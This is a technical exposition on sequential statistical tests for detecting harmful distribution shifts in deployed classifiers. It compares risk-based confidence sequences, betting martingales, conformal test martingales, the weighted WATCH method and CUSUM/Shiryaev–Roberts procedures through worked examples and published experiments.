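### Two confidence bounds and one alarm rule

The procedure has three steps:

1. Before launch, the operator computes an upper confidence bound U on the source risk from labelled cases. The chance that U is too low may be at most δ_S.
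2. After each new labelled case, the software computes a lower confidence bound L_t on the target risk or the running risk. These bounds form a confidence sequence, so the chance that any of them is ever too high is at most δ_T.
3. The monitor raises an alarm as soon as L_t > U + ε. For a relative tolerance, the condition is L_t > (1 + ε)U.

The false-alarm probability is at most δ_S + δ_T. To see why, suppose that the null hypothesis is true and that all the bounds are correct. Then, for every t,

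L_t ≤ target risk ≤ R_S + ε ≤ U + ε,

and the monitor stays silent. A false alarm therefore requires that U is too low or that some L_t is too high. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of these errors occurs is no more than the sum of their separate chances, δ_S + δ_T. The argument works whether or not the errors are independent. For a relative tolerance, the same chain holds with (1 + ε)R_S and (1 + ε)U.

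U needs to hold only once, so an ordinary confidence bound is enough, but L_t must be anytime-valid. Podkopaev and Ramdas usually split the error budget equally between the two bounds, for example 2.5% each for a total of 5%.

Later work has kept this design. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same alarm rule and the same split of the error, but changes the estimates in the bounds so that the monitor can also use unlabelled cases. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) applies the design to models that adapt while in use.

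### Betting on losses

One way to get L_t is to let a gambler bet against each candidate value m of the target risk. After each case, she multiplies her capital by

1 + λ(loss − m).

She chooses λ before she sees the loss. It must be at least 0 and less than 1/m, because at 1/m a case with no loss would take all her money. If the risk is R, the expected factor is 1 + λ(R − m), which is at most 1 whenever R is at most m. This calculation depends only on the mean loss, so under that condition the bet is fair or unfavourable to her whatever the distribution of losses.

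For a loss that is always 0 or 1, the best choice is λ = (R − m)/(m(1 − m)). With a limit of m = 0.15 and a true miss rate of R = 0.25, λ is 0.10/0.1275, or about 0.78. This gives the same factors as the earlier bet, about 1.67 for a miss and 0.88 for a correct case.

The confidence sequence drops a value m once the capital against it reaches 1/δ_T, which is 40 if δ_T is 2.5%. With Podkopaev and Ramdas's bets, the capital against a higher m is never larger than the capital against a lower one. L_t therefore passes the limit U + ε when the capital against that limit reaches 40, so the alarm rule with two bounds is also a single bet against the miss rate U + ε.

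### Which bounds allow the risk to drift

The simplest bound on an average of n losses is Hoeffding's, which adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) explains that this bound uses the largest variance a loss between 0 and 1 can have, which is 1/4, the variance of a fair coin toss. At a miss rate of 10%, the loss has a variance of only 0.09, so the margin is wider than it needs to be.

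Empirical Bernstein bounds estimate the variance from the data, while betting bounds adapt to it through the choice of λ. In *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) found in simulations that their betting bounds were much tighter than bounds based on Hoeffding or empirical Bernstein inequalities. Their betting bounds are valid only if every observation has the same expected value given the earlier ones.

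A gambler who adapts her bets needs this assumption. Suppose the sorting system never misses on odd-numbered items and misses 30% of the time on even-numbered ones. The running risk never exceeds 15%. But if the gambler bets only on the even-numbered items, her capital grows by about 7% per pair of items and reaches 40 after about 100 items. A lower bound computed from her capital would then be above 15%, and therefore above the running risk.

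If λ stays the same for every case, this cannot happen. For independent losses, the expected capital after t cases is the product of the factors 1 + λ(R_i − m). A product of positive numbers with a given average is largest when they are all equal, so the expected capital is at most (1 + λ(running risk − m))^t, which does not exceed 1 when the running risk is at most m. The actual capital divided by its expected value is a test martingale, and under the null hypothesis the capital never exceeds this martingale, so Ville's inequality still limits false alarms. The gambler may also split her money at the start among many fixed values of λ, because an average of such accounts has the same property.

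The conjugate-mixture empirical Bernstein bound, which Steven Howard and colleagues published in 2021, uses a mixture of this kind. Let S_t be the sum of the losses so far minus the sum of their expected values, and let V_t be the sum of the squared differences between each loss and the average of the losses before it. For each fixed λ between 0 and 1, the process

exp(λS_t − ψ(λ)V_t), with ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ,

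is not expected to grow. The software averages this process over many values of λ and finds numerically the largest S_t at which the average stays below 1/δ_T. It divides this value by t and subtracts the result from the average loss, which gives L_t. Since λ is constant within each process, the true risks enter only through their sum, so the bound applies to the running risk even if the risk keeps changing.

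| Bound on the target risk | Adapts to the variance | Allows the risk to drift |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, with changing weights | No | No |
| Empirical Bernstein, with changing weights | Yes | No |
| Betting, with changing bets | Yes | No |
| Empirical Bernstein, with a mixture of fixed weights | Yes | Yes |

The bounds with changing weights fail under drift for a similar reason. They estimate a weighted average of the risks, and in the versions that Podkopaev and Ramdas tried, the weights depend on the case number. The Hoeffding version gives early cases the most weight, so if the risk was high at first and then fell, its weighted average is higher than the running risk.

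Allowing for drift does little to loosen the bound. When Podkopaev and Ramdas compared the bounds on data with a constant risk, the betting bound was tighter than the mixture bound only for a small number of cases. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* also uses the mixture bound for the target, because it makes the fewest assumptions, and Hoeffding's bound for the source.

### What an uncertain baseline costs

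The baseline bound U raises the limit that the gambler bets against. Suppose the miss rate is 25% from the first day after launch, and each of the two bounds has an error probability of 0.025. If the operator knew the 10% baseline exactly, the limit would be 15%. The logarithm of the capital would grow by 0.034 per case, so the capital would reach 1/0.025 = 40 after about ln(40)/0.034 = 109 cases.

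If the operator instead estimates the baseline from 1,000 cases and the observed miss rate is exactly 10%, Hoeffding's bound adds √(ln(40)/2,000), or 0.043, to the limit, raising it from 15% to 19.3%. A miss rate of 25% is much harder to distinguish from this higher limit, so the delay grows to about 380 cases.

The table gives the same calculation for other baselines. The margin of 0.025 comes from Podkopaev and Ramdas, who report it for 1,000 cases in a simulation with an error rate of about 13%, using bounds that adapt to the variance.

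| Baseline | Limit | Growth per case | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10% | 15.0% | 3.4% | 109 |
| 10,000 cases, Hoeffding | 16.4% | 2.4% | 150 |
| 1,000 cases, margin of 0.025 | 17.5% | 1.8% | 210 |
| 1,000 cases, Hoeffding | 19.3% | 1.0% | 380 |
| 1,000 cases, Hoeffding, relative tolerance of 50% | 21.4% | 0.4% | 1,000 |

These delays assume the best possible bet, so a gambler who has to learn the new miss rate needs somewhat longer. The relative test is slowest because it multiplies both the baseline and its uncertainty by 1.5.

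A wide margin can also hide a harmful shift permanently. If the miss rate settles at 18%, above the 15% that the operators accept but below the limit of 19.3%, the chance that the monitor ever raises an alarm is at most 2.5%. With only 200 baseline cases, Hoeffding's margin would be 9.6 percentage points, and even the jump to 25% would be practically undetectable. One of the simplest ways to make the monitor faster is therefore to narrow the margin, either by using a tighter bound or by labelling more cases before launch, which the operator pays for only once.

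### Class proportions, blurred digits and fog

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the procedure on the two overlapping classes of points described earlier, with 25% of the source cases in class 1. They used 1,000 source cases and tolerated a rise of 5 percentage points in the error rate. For each of 20 target shares of class 1 between 10% and 90%, they drew up to 2,000 target cases in batches of 50 and repeated the run 250 times.

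Stronger harmful shifts triggered more alarms, and after fewer cases. The betting bounds gave the most powerful test. By exact calculation, the error rate passes the tolerance when the share of class 1 reaches about 44%. With a baseline margin of 2.5 points, the bet is against an error rate that corresponds to a share of about 53%, so the test can be expected to miss most harmful shifts that put the share between 44% and 53%.

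In a second simulation, the share of class 1 started at 25% and rose by 10 percentage points after every 200 cases until it reached 85%. Only the mixture bound, of those compared, is valid for such a drift, and the test based on it consistently detected the harmful rise. By the same calculation, the current error rate passes the tolerance after 400 cases, but the running risk does so only after about 940.

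They also tried a harmful covariate shift. Half of the points lay around the centre of a circle and half around its edge, and the label depended on the distance from the centre. In the source data, the outer points covered only a third of the circle, so a straight line separated the two groups well. In the target data, they covered the whole circle, and the same line misclassified many of them, although the relation between position and label had not changed. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points and 100 source cases, the test detected the shift after a small number of target cases.

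The experiments on real images used a betting bound for the source and the mixture bound for the target. For MNIST-C, a dataset of handwritten digits with artificial corruptions, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small neural network on clean digits and set the tolerance at a 10-point rise in the error rate. They ran the test 50 times for each kind of image. They tried motion blur, a zigzag line drawn across the digit, and translation, which moves the digit within the image. Only translation was consistently harmful, although it arguably looks the mildest to a person. The result was the same for five separately trained networks.

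They monitored the set-valued predictor on which the sorting example is modelled, using CIFAR-10-C, a collection of small photographs with artificial corruptions, and the same 10% miss rate and 5-point tolerance. They added fog at three levels of severity, and only the heaviest was consistently harmful. Building the sets for a 5% miss rate instead made them larger and the fog less harmful, but the heaviest fog still consistently caused alarms. Larger sets can therefore reduce the harm from a shift, but they also lead to more deferral.

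### Testing for a violation at any single time

The running risk can hide a bad period behind a long good one. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, therefore test a stricter null hypothesis, under which the risk stays within a limit m at every single time:

E[loss of case t | all earlier cases] ≤ m for every t.

They fix m in advance instead of estimating a baseline, so the bet can use the whole error budget δ. The loss must lie between 0 and 1, and the correct label must arrive after each decision. They allow any kind of shift. The cases need not be independent, because the hypothesis concerns the expected loss given everything before it. This matters when a model's decisions influence the cases it receives later.

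The test again multiplies the capital by 1 + λ(loss − m) after each case and raises an alarm when the capital reaches 1/δ. Under this null hypothesis, every factor has an expected value of at most 1 given the past, even if the gambler changes λ between cases. Ville's inequality therefore limits the false-alarm probability to at most δ. In the example with a 30% miss rate on every second item, the adaptive gambler's alarm would now be correct, since the miss rate exceeds 15% on half of the items.

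Under the null hypothesis, the risk never exceeds the limit, even for one case, but the test can't detect a violation that lasts for only one case. Since λ is below 1/m, no case can multiply the capital by more than 1/m. With a limit of 15%, that factor is 6.7, so a single case can't raise the capital from one unit to the 20 needed for an alarm. Timans and colleagues prove that the alarm will certainly sound if the risk exceeds the limit at all but finitely many times. Their proof treats the excess as having a minimum size. An alarm is thus evidence that the risk was too high at some time, but short violations can occur without causing an alarm.

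They also derive how the detection delay scales. Suppose the risk is within the limit for T cases and then exceeds it by μ. If λ is small and constant, each later case adds about λμ to the logarithm of the capital. In the worst case, none of the first T cases caused any loss, and the logarithm has fallen by about λmT. The delay is then roughly

(ln(1/δ) + λmT)/(λμ).

A larger violation shortens the delay, and a long quiet period before the shift lengthens it. The formula underestimates the delay when bets are large, because it replaces ln(1 + x) with x. In the sorting example, with a shift at launch, λ = 0.78 and δ = 5%, the formula gives a delay of 38 cases, whereas the exact growth rate gives about 90.

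### Outliers, satellite images and a ship's turbine

In the experiments, Timans and colleagues set both m and δ to 10%. They chose λ with an approximation from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which takes the average past loss minus m and divides this difference by the variance of the losses plus the difference squared. The gambler bets nothing while the average is below m, and λ is capped at 1/(2m). For the shifted sorting example, with its true mean and variance and a limit of 15%, the formula gives a λ of 0.51 instead of the ideal 0.78, which reduces growth only from 3.4% to 3.0% per case.

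One method runs a separate bet for each of many candidate decision thresholds. A threshold stays acceptable until the capital of the bet against it reaches 10. If every candidate fails, choosing another threshold from the same list won't help. The false-alarm guarantee applies to each threshold separately, so it doesn't cover an operator who keeps switching to whichever threshold looks best.

In the outlier task, an image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs had to flag pictures of house numbers as outliers. It flagged an image when its prediction was too uncertain. Missed outliers and wrongly flagged photographs both counted as errors. The share of outliers started at zero and rose by 5 percentage points every 200 images.

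The other two tasks involved prediction sets whose miss rate changed over time. In one, a classifier trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2012 predicted land use in images from 2013 to 2017. The miss rate fell slightly in the second test year and then rose sharply. In the other, a model trained on data from a healthy naval gas turbine predicted the condition of its compressor as the equipment wore out.

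Timans and colleagues compared their product of bets with three alternatives: the average loss with no confidence margin, a sum of bets, and a product based on an empirical Bernstein bound. The table gives the mean delay, measured in cases, over all thresholds and 50 runs, when cases arrived one at a time.

| Stream | Past cases used | Raw average | Product of bets | Sum of bets | Empirical Bernstein |
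|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers | All | 408 | 563 | 694 | 807 |
| Outliers | Last 50 | 77 | 349 | 444 | 833 |
| Satellite images | All | 166 | 262 | 340 | 324 |
| Satellite images | Last 365 | 137 | 239 | 314 | 329 |
| Turbine | All | 1,373 | 1,416 | 1,469 | 3,527 |
| Turbine | Last 50 | 146 | 394 | 438 | 1,077 |

The raw average raised the alarm fastest in every row, but often too early. On the outlier stream with a window of 50 cases, its false-alarm rate exceeded 10% for 71% of the thresholds. This is not evidence against Podkopaev and Ramdas's procedure, which uses a confidence bound on the running risk instead of the raw average.

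Of the three other methods, the product of bets was the fastest, and none of the three raised a false alarm in any setting. The allowed false alarm rate was 10%, so the tests were more conservative than necessary, probably because few thresholds kept the risk right at the limit for long. The sum of bets has a weaker theoretical basis than this result suggests. Its alarm level comes from the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which limits the chance of a false alarm at one chosen time but not over repeated checks.

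The window shortened the delays most on the turbine data, where the model worked well for a long time before the decline. The test remains valid if the software uses the window only to choose λ, since λ still depends only on past cases. But a product taken over just the last 50 cases would not be a test martingale, so Ville's inequality would not apply to it.

The delays also varied widely. On the satellite images with a one-year window, the product of bets had a mean delay of 239 cases and a standard deviation of 280. On a stream that switched to outliers almost at once, its mean delay was 91 cases. Much of that delay was probably due to a rule that no method could raise an alarm during the first 100 cases.

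Larger batches reduced the delay but required more labels. On the stream with a gradually rising share of outliers and a window of 50 steps, batches of ten cut the mean delay from 349 steps to 176. Those 176 steps required 1,760 labels, about five times as many as the single-case version needed. Batches therefore help when many labels arrive at once anyway, but not when an operator has to pay for each label.

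## Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

When the correct labels arrive soon after the decisions, an operator can use either kind of test, and the two can give different results. If the sorting system's miss rate drifts from 10% to 13%, a conformal test martingale with a long record of earlier cases can raise an alarm, while the risk test raises none, because the rise is within the tolerance. If the miss rate was already 25% when the record began and has stayed there, the risk test raises an alarm and the martingale does not.

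| | Conformal test martingale | Risk test |
|---|---|---|
| Needs before launch | Scores of past cases | Labelled cases for the baseline, a bounded loss and a tolerance |
| Needs after launch | Scores, which may or may not require labels | Correct labels |
| Responds to | Any change in the distribution of scores | A rise in risk beyond the tolerance |
| Cannot detect | A high but constant error rate | A change that leaves the average loss the same |
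| Limits false alarms if | The cases are exchangeable | The risk stays within the limit |

The last row matters most for harmless shifts. A harmless drift breaks exchangeability, so the martingale's guarantee does not limit the alarms it causes. With the risk test, any alarm caused by a harmless drift is a false alarm, and the operator sets the maximum probability of a false alarm.

### Five simulations of drift

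Podkopaev and Ramdas tested how well conformal test martingales separate harmful from harmless shifts. They reused their two overlapping classes of points, with 25% of the source cases in class 1. The error rate of the best rule for that source rises linearly with the share of class 1.

The nonconformity score was the total probability that the model gives to labels it ranks above the correct one. It was chosen so that a case would count as strange when the model gets it wrong. Each scenario was run 50 times. The error rates in the table come from an exact calculation.

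| Scenario | Share of class 1 | Error rate | Behaviour of the martingales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 75% from the first case | 26% | No growth |
| Start after 100 source cases | 25%, then 75% | 13%, then 26% | A small fraction raised an alarm |
| Slow harmless drift | 10% to 45%, in steps of 5 points every 75 cases | 9% to 18% | No consistent detection |
| Slow harmful drift | 50% to 85%, in steps of 5 points every 75 cases | 19% to 29% | Much the same as under harmless drift |
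| Sharp harmful drift | 10% to 90%, in steps of 20 points every 150 cases | 9% to 30% | Consistent alarms |

In the cold start, the martingales behaved as the theory predicts. Every case came from the same distribution, so the stream was exchangeable and contained no shift to detect. The error rate was twice the source rate, but the martingales could not detect this difference because the stream included no source cases for comparison.

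With 100 source cases in the record, the bettor could make only a little money. If she uses only whether each prediction was right or wrong, even the best possible bets can't raise her capital above about 200 units. With 1,000 source cases, the limit would be about 10^23. Podkopaev and Ramdas also had her bet with the mixture of power functions, which was slow in the comparison by Volkhonskiy and colleagues. Another weakness was the score, which is zero for every correct prediction and varies only among the wrong ones.

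The results on the two slow drifts count most against the martingales, because an operator would want to ignore the first drift and stop the second. However, the share of class 1 rises by 35 percentage points at the same pace in both streams, so the error rate rises by the same 9.3 points. The second drift is harmful because it starts from a higher level, and the martingale has no information about that level because both streams begin without any source cases. A record of 1,000 source cases would probably have separated them. The harmful stream would have looked worse than that record from the start, while the harmless one would at first have looked better.

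The running risk separates the two streams easily. Averaged over the whole stream, it is 13.4% for the harmless drift and 24.0% for the harmful one. With a tolerance of 5 points, the limit is 17.7%. (At its last step, the harmless drift reaches a current error rate of 18.0%, slightly above the limit, but the running risk stays well below it.)

Podkopaev and Ramdas have a second objection, which a longer record would not remove. They designed their score to reflect the model's performance, but they found no interpretable way to build the size of the harm into the martingale. The capital measures the strength of the evidence for a change. A small change observed over many cases can produce as much capital as a large change observed over few, so no alarm level corresponds to "a rise of 5 points". Betting only on small p-values would stop the alarms over improvements, but not those over small,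 tolerable losses.

### Weighting the earlier cases

WATCH (Prinster et al., 2025) keeps the martingale but tests a different null hypothesis. This one allows the inputs to change, as long as the relation between input and label stays the same and the software has estimated the change in the inputs correctly. The software then weights the earlier cases so that together they resemble the new inputs.

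The weighted p-value of a new case is

p = Σ w_i × [1 if v_i > v_new, θ if v_i = v_new, and 0 otherwise].

Here v_i is the score of case i, θ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the weights w_i add up to 1. The sum includes the new case. If all the weights are equal, the result is the ordinary conformal p-value.

The right weight for a case in the unordered bag, which here includes the new case, is the probability that it arrived last. This probability is the same for every case under exchangeability, but under a covariate shift it is proportional to the density ratio g(x)/f(x), where f and g are the densities of inputs before and after the shift. An input that has become three times as common gets three times its former weight, before the software rescales the weights to add up to 1.

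Suppose 200 of the sorting system's 1,000 calibration items are scans and 800 are typed documents. The threshold misses the right label for 30% of the scans and 5% of the typed documents, which makes 60 + 40 = 100 misses, or 10%. After launch, the share of scans rises to 60%, while the miss rate for each type stays the same. The overall miss rate is now 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%.

The density ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3 for scans and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for typed documents. Ignoring the item's own small weight, a new item that scores exactly at the old threshold has an ordinary p-value of 100/1,000 = 0.10 and a weighted p-value of (60 × 3 + 40 × 0.5)/1,000 = 0.20. The weighted value matches how often scores this high now occur. The weighted p-values are therefore uniform again, and the gambler can't expect to profit by betting against uniformity.

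In this example, the weighted martingale raises no alarm even though the old threshold now misses the right label 20% of the time, above the limit of 15%. WATCH deals with this by also using the weights to build the prediction sets. It raises the threshold until the scores above it carry only 10% of the weight. This brings the miss rate back to 10%, but it also makes the sets larger, which leads to more deferral. An operator who ran the weighted martingale but kept the old threshold would get no warning of a harmful covariate shift.

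As with ordinary conformal p-values, the test also requires the weighted p-values to be independent of each other. Prinster and colleagues originally claimed that correct weights guarantee this independence for any joint distribution, but they found a counterexample with three cases. Their 2026 revision of the paper adds a condition to the theorem called bag sufficiency, under which a new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. Independent cases always meet this condition, and the cases are independent under the null hypothesis that WATCH tests, so the correction does not affect its experiments.

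### How WATCH starts adapting and what its alarms mean

WATCH runs two martingales side by side. The main one uses a score based on the model's predictions and the correct labels. The other uses only the inputs, and its score is the distance from a new input to the nearest earlier ones. The procedure is:

1. At launch, both are ordinary conformal test martingales with equal weights.
2. When the capital of the inputs-only martingale passes a preset level, the software starts to estimate the density ratio. It trains a classifier to tell earlier inputs from new ones and updates the classifier after every case. If the classifier can easily recognise an input as new, that input has become more common.
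3. From then on, the main martingale uses weighted p-values. The software also stops adding new cases to the record.
4. If the capital of the main martingale passes its own alarm level, WATCH raises an alarm.

Freezing the record also prevents later cases from making the shift look normal. But the record is frozen only if the inputs-only martingale reacts. Under a pure concept shift, the record keeps growing, and the main martingale remains an ordinary one.

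Prinster and colleagues use the two martingales together to work out the cause of an alarm:

| Inputs-only martingale | Main martingale | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts | Silent | A mild covariate shift to which the system has adapted |
| Reacts | Alarm | A covariate shift too extreme to adapt to |
| Silent | Alarm | A concept shift |

In their sepsis example, the young adults give the first pattern, the much older patients the second and the new microbial strain the third.

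The readings are best treated as a first guess about where to look. They assume that only one kind of shift happens at a time. If the patients get older while a new strain spreads, both martingales may react, and the table would point to an extreme covariate shift alone. A label shift can cause the same confusion. In the two-class simulations, a change in the share of class 1 alters both the distribution of the inputs and the probability of each label at a given input. A covariate shift can also look like a concept shift if it causes large errors at once, because the main martingale may raise an alarm before the inputs-only one has reacted.

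### When the estimated ratio is wrong

Like the ordinary martingale, WATCH relies on Ville's inequality, but its null hypothesis also requires a correct density ratio. If the estimated ratio is wrong, the null hypothesis is false, and the guarantee no longer limits the probability of an alarm, even if the relation between input and label has not changed.

In the sorting example, suppose the software estimates that scans make up 40% of the new items, when their true share is 60%. It then gives scans a ratio of 2 and typed documents a ratio of 0.75. With these weights, the expected share of new scores above the old threshold is 15%, but the actual share is 20%. If the estimate stayed at this value, the best bet on this difference would add an average of 0.009 per case to the logarithm of the capital. The capital would reach 100 units after about 510 cases, raising an alarm caused entirely by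 the error in the estimate.

An error in the other direction can hide a concept shift. If the software estimated the share of scans at 80%, it would predict that 25% of new scores lie above the old threshold. Suppose the true share is still 60%, but the miss rate for scans has risen from 30% to 38%. Then 25% of new scores do lie above the threshold, so a bet on how many scores exceed it makes no money.

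Some error is unavoidable because the classifier has seen few shifted inputs when the weighting starts, and its estimate changes after every case. The inputs-only martingale also takes time to react, so some shifted cases enter the record before the record is frozen, although the null hypothesis treats all of its cases as coming from before the shift. Prinster and colleagues leave a theory for approximate weights to future work. Until it exists, the stated false-alarm probability is only a rough guide for a system that has started to adapt.

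WATCH separately handles the failure that occurs when a new input is unlike anything in the calibration data. The input's own weight then becomes very large compared with the weights of the earlier cases. Once it reaches 10% of the total, a weighted prediction set with a 10% error target has to include every label, which makes the set useless, though still valid. With 1,000 calibration items, this happens when a type of item has become roughly 110 times as common as before. WATCH then sets the random number θ to zero, which makes the p-value smaller than it should be and pushes the capital towards an alarm. Prinster and colleagues break the p-value's uniformity on purpose, because a system that can meet its target only by returning every label needs attention. Without that uniformity, Ville's inequality no longer applies to an alarm to which such cases contributed.

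### Results on survey data and corrupted images

Prinster and colleagues tested adaptation on the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US survey of healthcare use and costs. A neural network made the predictions, and they used a third of the data for calibration. The first 500 of the 3,000 test cases came from the original distribution, and the rest came from a sample biased towards certain inputs. They repeated the experiment with 200 random seeds.

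After the shift, the coverage of the ordinary prediction intervals rose above its 90% target, so the intervals were wider than necessary. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm even though the shift was harmless. With weighting, the intervals became narrower, coverage stayed at about 90%, and the main martingale raised no alarm. Adaptation can therefore make predictions more useful as well as prevent unnecessary alarms.

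They also varied the severity of a shift, using the small photographs of CIFAR-10-C with artificially increased brightness. They averaged five runs for each of four mixes of clean and brightened test images:

| Test images | Ordinary martingale | Weighted martingale |
|---|---|---|
| All clean | No alarm | No alarm |
| More than half clean, the rest at level 1 | Quick alarm | No alarm |
| 40% clean, the rest at level 3 | – | Some growth, no alarm |
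| 30% clean, the rest at level 5 | – | Alarm |

A monitor meant to ignore mild shifts should behave this way. But the set-up helped the weighted martingale, because its calibration data already included some brightened images, which made the weights easier to estimate. After an unexpected shift in deployment, the software would have to estimate the weights from the incoming cases alone.

The experiment tested the diagnosis on a mild covariate shift, an extreme covariate shift and a concept shift created in the survey data. In each case, the paths of the two martingales, averaged over 200 seeds, followed the expected pattern. An average can hide individual runs that would have pointed to the wrong cause, so the experiment supports the method in principle but does not establish its error rate.

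### Speed on harmful concept shifts

The direct comparison with the risk test used concept shifts in the survey data and in two other datasets, on bike rentals and superconductors. The risk test monitored how often the weighted prediction sets missed the right answer. Prinster and colleagues set the false-alarm probability to 1% for the tests that run from launch. They also compared versions that restart at every case, tuned to an average run length of 20,000 cases. The table gives mean detection delays over 200 seeds.

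| Method | Survey | Bike rentals | Superconductors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted martingale | 116 | 190 | 173 |
| Ordinary martingale | 115 | 192 | 170 |
| Risk test | 537 | 603 | 803 |
| Weighted martingale, restarted | 102 | 156 | 143 |
| Risk test, restarted | 111 | 154 | 193 |
| Risk test, restarted, batches of 50 | 197 | 241 | 289 |

Without restarts, the risk test took three to five times as long to raise an alarm as the weighted martingale. The weighting did not cause this difference, because the ordinary martingale was just as fast. This is expected, since the inputs did not change and so did not trigger the software's adaptation. The benefit of WATCH over an ordinary martingale is that it raises fewer alarms under mild covariate shifts.

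With restarts, the martingale's lead nearly disappears. The risk test was about as fast on bike rentals, slightly slower on the survey and about a third slower on superconductors. So much of the original gap probably comes from the cases before the shift, which reduce the capital of a test that has been running since launch. But the restarted risk test needs far more computation because it updates a separate test for every possible starting point. Its total work grows with the square of the number of cases, while the restarted martingale's grows in proportion to that number.

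### Why the two papers rank the methods differently

Podkopaev and Ramdas conclude that martingales detect slow drifts poorly and are inferior to their risk test when a sharp shift comes early in a deployment. Prinster and colleagues find martingales several times faster. Both results can be right, because the experiments differ and each paper's setup favours its own method.

The earlier paper's martingales had at most 100 source cases in their record, which limited their growth. In the survey experiment on adaptation, the record held a third of the dataset. An operator who set the threshold by conformal prediction already has calibration scores, so the cold start has little relevance to such a system. It is more relevant to someone who buys a model without its calibration data.

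The speed of the change also matters. Prinster and colleagues introduced each shift at a single point, so the new scores differed sharply from a record made up almost entirely of old ones. In the slow drifts of the earlier paper, each step changed the share of class 1 by only 5 points, and 75 cases from that step entered the record before the next step began. The martingale therefore had to detect a series of small changes while the record it compared them with was also changing.

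Prinster and colleagues also set the risk test's tolerance to zero, which made it faster than it would be in normal use. In the sorting example, with a baseline of exactly 10% and no tolerance, the best bet for the risk test has the same factors as the best conformal bet right after launch. Its capital then grows by 9.2% per case, compared with 3.4% under a tolerance of 5 points. But a risk test without a tolerance treats a rise from 10% to 10.5% as harmful, so the comparison leaves out the main reason for using a risk test. It measures speed on shifts that everyone would want to detect, whereas the earlier paper was mainly about whether an alarm means harm.

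The risk test also needs an extra set of labelled cases to estimate the baseline, and its limit must include a margin for the uncertainty of that estimate. If the margin is 2.5 points, the limit in the sorting example rises from 10% to 12.5% even without a tolerance, and growth falls from 9.2% to 5.8% per case. The martingale needs no second set because it compares new scores directly with the calibration scores. It can also use the full rank of each score, while the risk test for prediction sets uses only whether the set missed the right answer. If errors grow after a shift but many stay just inside the prediction intervals, the martingale gains evidence from cases that the risk test counts as hits.

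A fairer comparison would give the martingale a long record and a good bet, give the risk test a positive tolerance, and include both harmless and harmful drifts. On present evidence, a martingale with a long record and a good bet is likely to react sooner to a sudden change, but the risk test is the better guide to whether the change is harmful.

### Which test to use

The risk test is the better choice if correct labels arrive soon and the operator can say how large a rise in the error rate is too large. It suits systems whose inputs drift all the time, because harmless drift does not trigger it. It also works for a new system with little history, provided there are enough labelled cases for a baseline or the operator sets a fixed limit. If an alarm leads to a disruptive step, such as taking the system out of service, the operator can justify it by showing that the error rate was above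 the agreed limit.

An ordinary conformal test martingale is preferable if the operator has at least several hundred calibration cases, expects sudden changes and can investigate harmless alarms with little effort. It can run before any labels arrive if its score uses only inputs, but an alarm then shows only that the inputs have changed. It also suits systems where exchangeability itself matters, for example because someone has promised 90% coverage based on it.

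WATCH is worth the extra complexity if the mix of inputs changes often, the new inputs still resemble some of the calibration data, and the software can adjust the prediction sets along with the monitor. If the threshold must stay fixed, for instance because a regulator approved it, the weighted martingale monitors a system that the operator isn't running, so the risk test should replace it.

An operator can also run two tests and split the allowed false-alarm probability between them. In the sorting system, an ordinary martingale and a risk test could each get 2.5%. As long as the items are exchangeable and the miss rate is within its limit, the chance that either test ever raises an alarm is at most 5%. If the items drift harmlessly, the 2.5% bound still holds for the risk test but not for the martingale. The operator therefore has reason to look at recent items if only the martingale raises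 an alarm, and to change how the system decides if the risk test does.

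## Setting the alarm level: false alarms against detection delay

Most of the tests described so far limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. The longer such a test runs on a healthy system, the longer it takes to detect a later change. This added delay is small if the system is replaced after a few thousand cases, but it becomes large over years of use.

### How a test started once loses sensitivity

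If the sorting system's miss rate jumps to 25% after 1,000 good cases, the gambler who bets against a 15% miss rate needs about 1,900 shifted cases to raise an alarm. If the jump comes after 10,000 good cases, she has only about 10^−267 units left by then and needs about 18,300 shifted cases.

A test of the running risk has a similar problem. If the miss rate jumps from 10% to 25% after 10,000 cases, the running miss rate doesn't pass 15% until 5,000 cases later. By then the system has made about 1,250 errors since the jump, 750 more than it would have made at its old rate.

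Conformal test martingales lose capital more slowly, but the losses still become large over a long run. Vovk and colleagues simulated the Simple Jumper 100,000 times on p-values that were exactly uniform. After a million cases, its median capital was 10^−1720. The expected capital is still 1 in theory, but that average depends on paths so rare that none appeared in the 100,000 simulations.

### CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts

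Two classical procedures avoid this by looking at how much the capital has grown recently instead of how large it is. Let S_n be the gambler's capital after n cases, so that S_n/S_i is the factor by which it has grown since case i. The CUSUM procedure, which Ewan Page published in 1954, takes the largest of these factors over all earlier starting points:

γ_n = max of S_n/S_i over i = 0, …, n − 1.

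The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, from the 1960s, takes their sum:

ψ_n = sum of S_n/S_i over i = 0, …, n − 1.

Either procedure raises an alarm when its statistic reaches a level c. Losses from before a change no longer matter, because one of the starting points is the moment of the change. Ramdas and colleagues describe the sum as the wealth of a gambler who bets an extra dollar at every step. CUSUM counts only the dollar that has grown the most, so it is equivalent to starting a new test at every case and stopping when any of them reaches c.

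The software doesn't have to store all the starting points. Both statistics start at 0 and follow a simple recursion:

γ_n = (S_n/S_(n−1)) × max(γ_(n−1), 1)

ψ_n = (S_n/S_(n−1)) × (ψ_(n−1) + 1)

In the sorting example, S_n is 5/3 of S_(n−1) after a miss and 15/17 of it after a hit. Six cases would change the statistics as follows.

| Case | Outcome | Capital | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
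| 1 | Hit | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | Hit | 0.78 | 0.88 | 1.66 |
| 3 | Miss | 1.30 | 1.67 | 4.43 |
| 4 | Miss | 2.16 | 2.78 | 9.06 |
| 5 | Hit | 1.91 | 2.45 | 8.87 |
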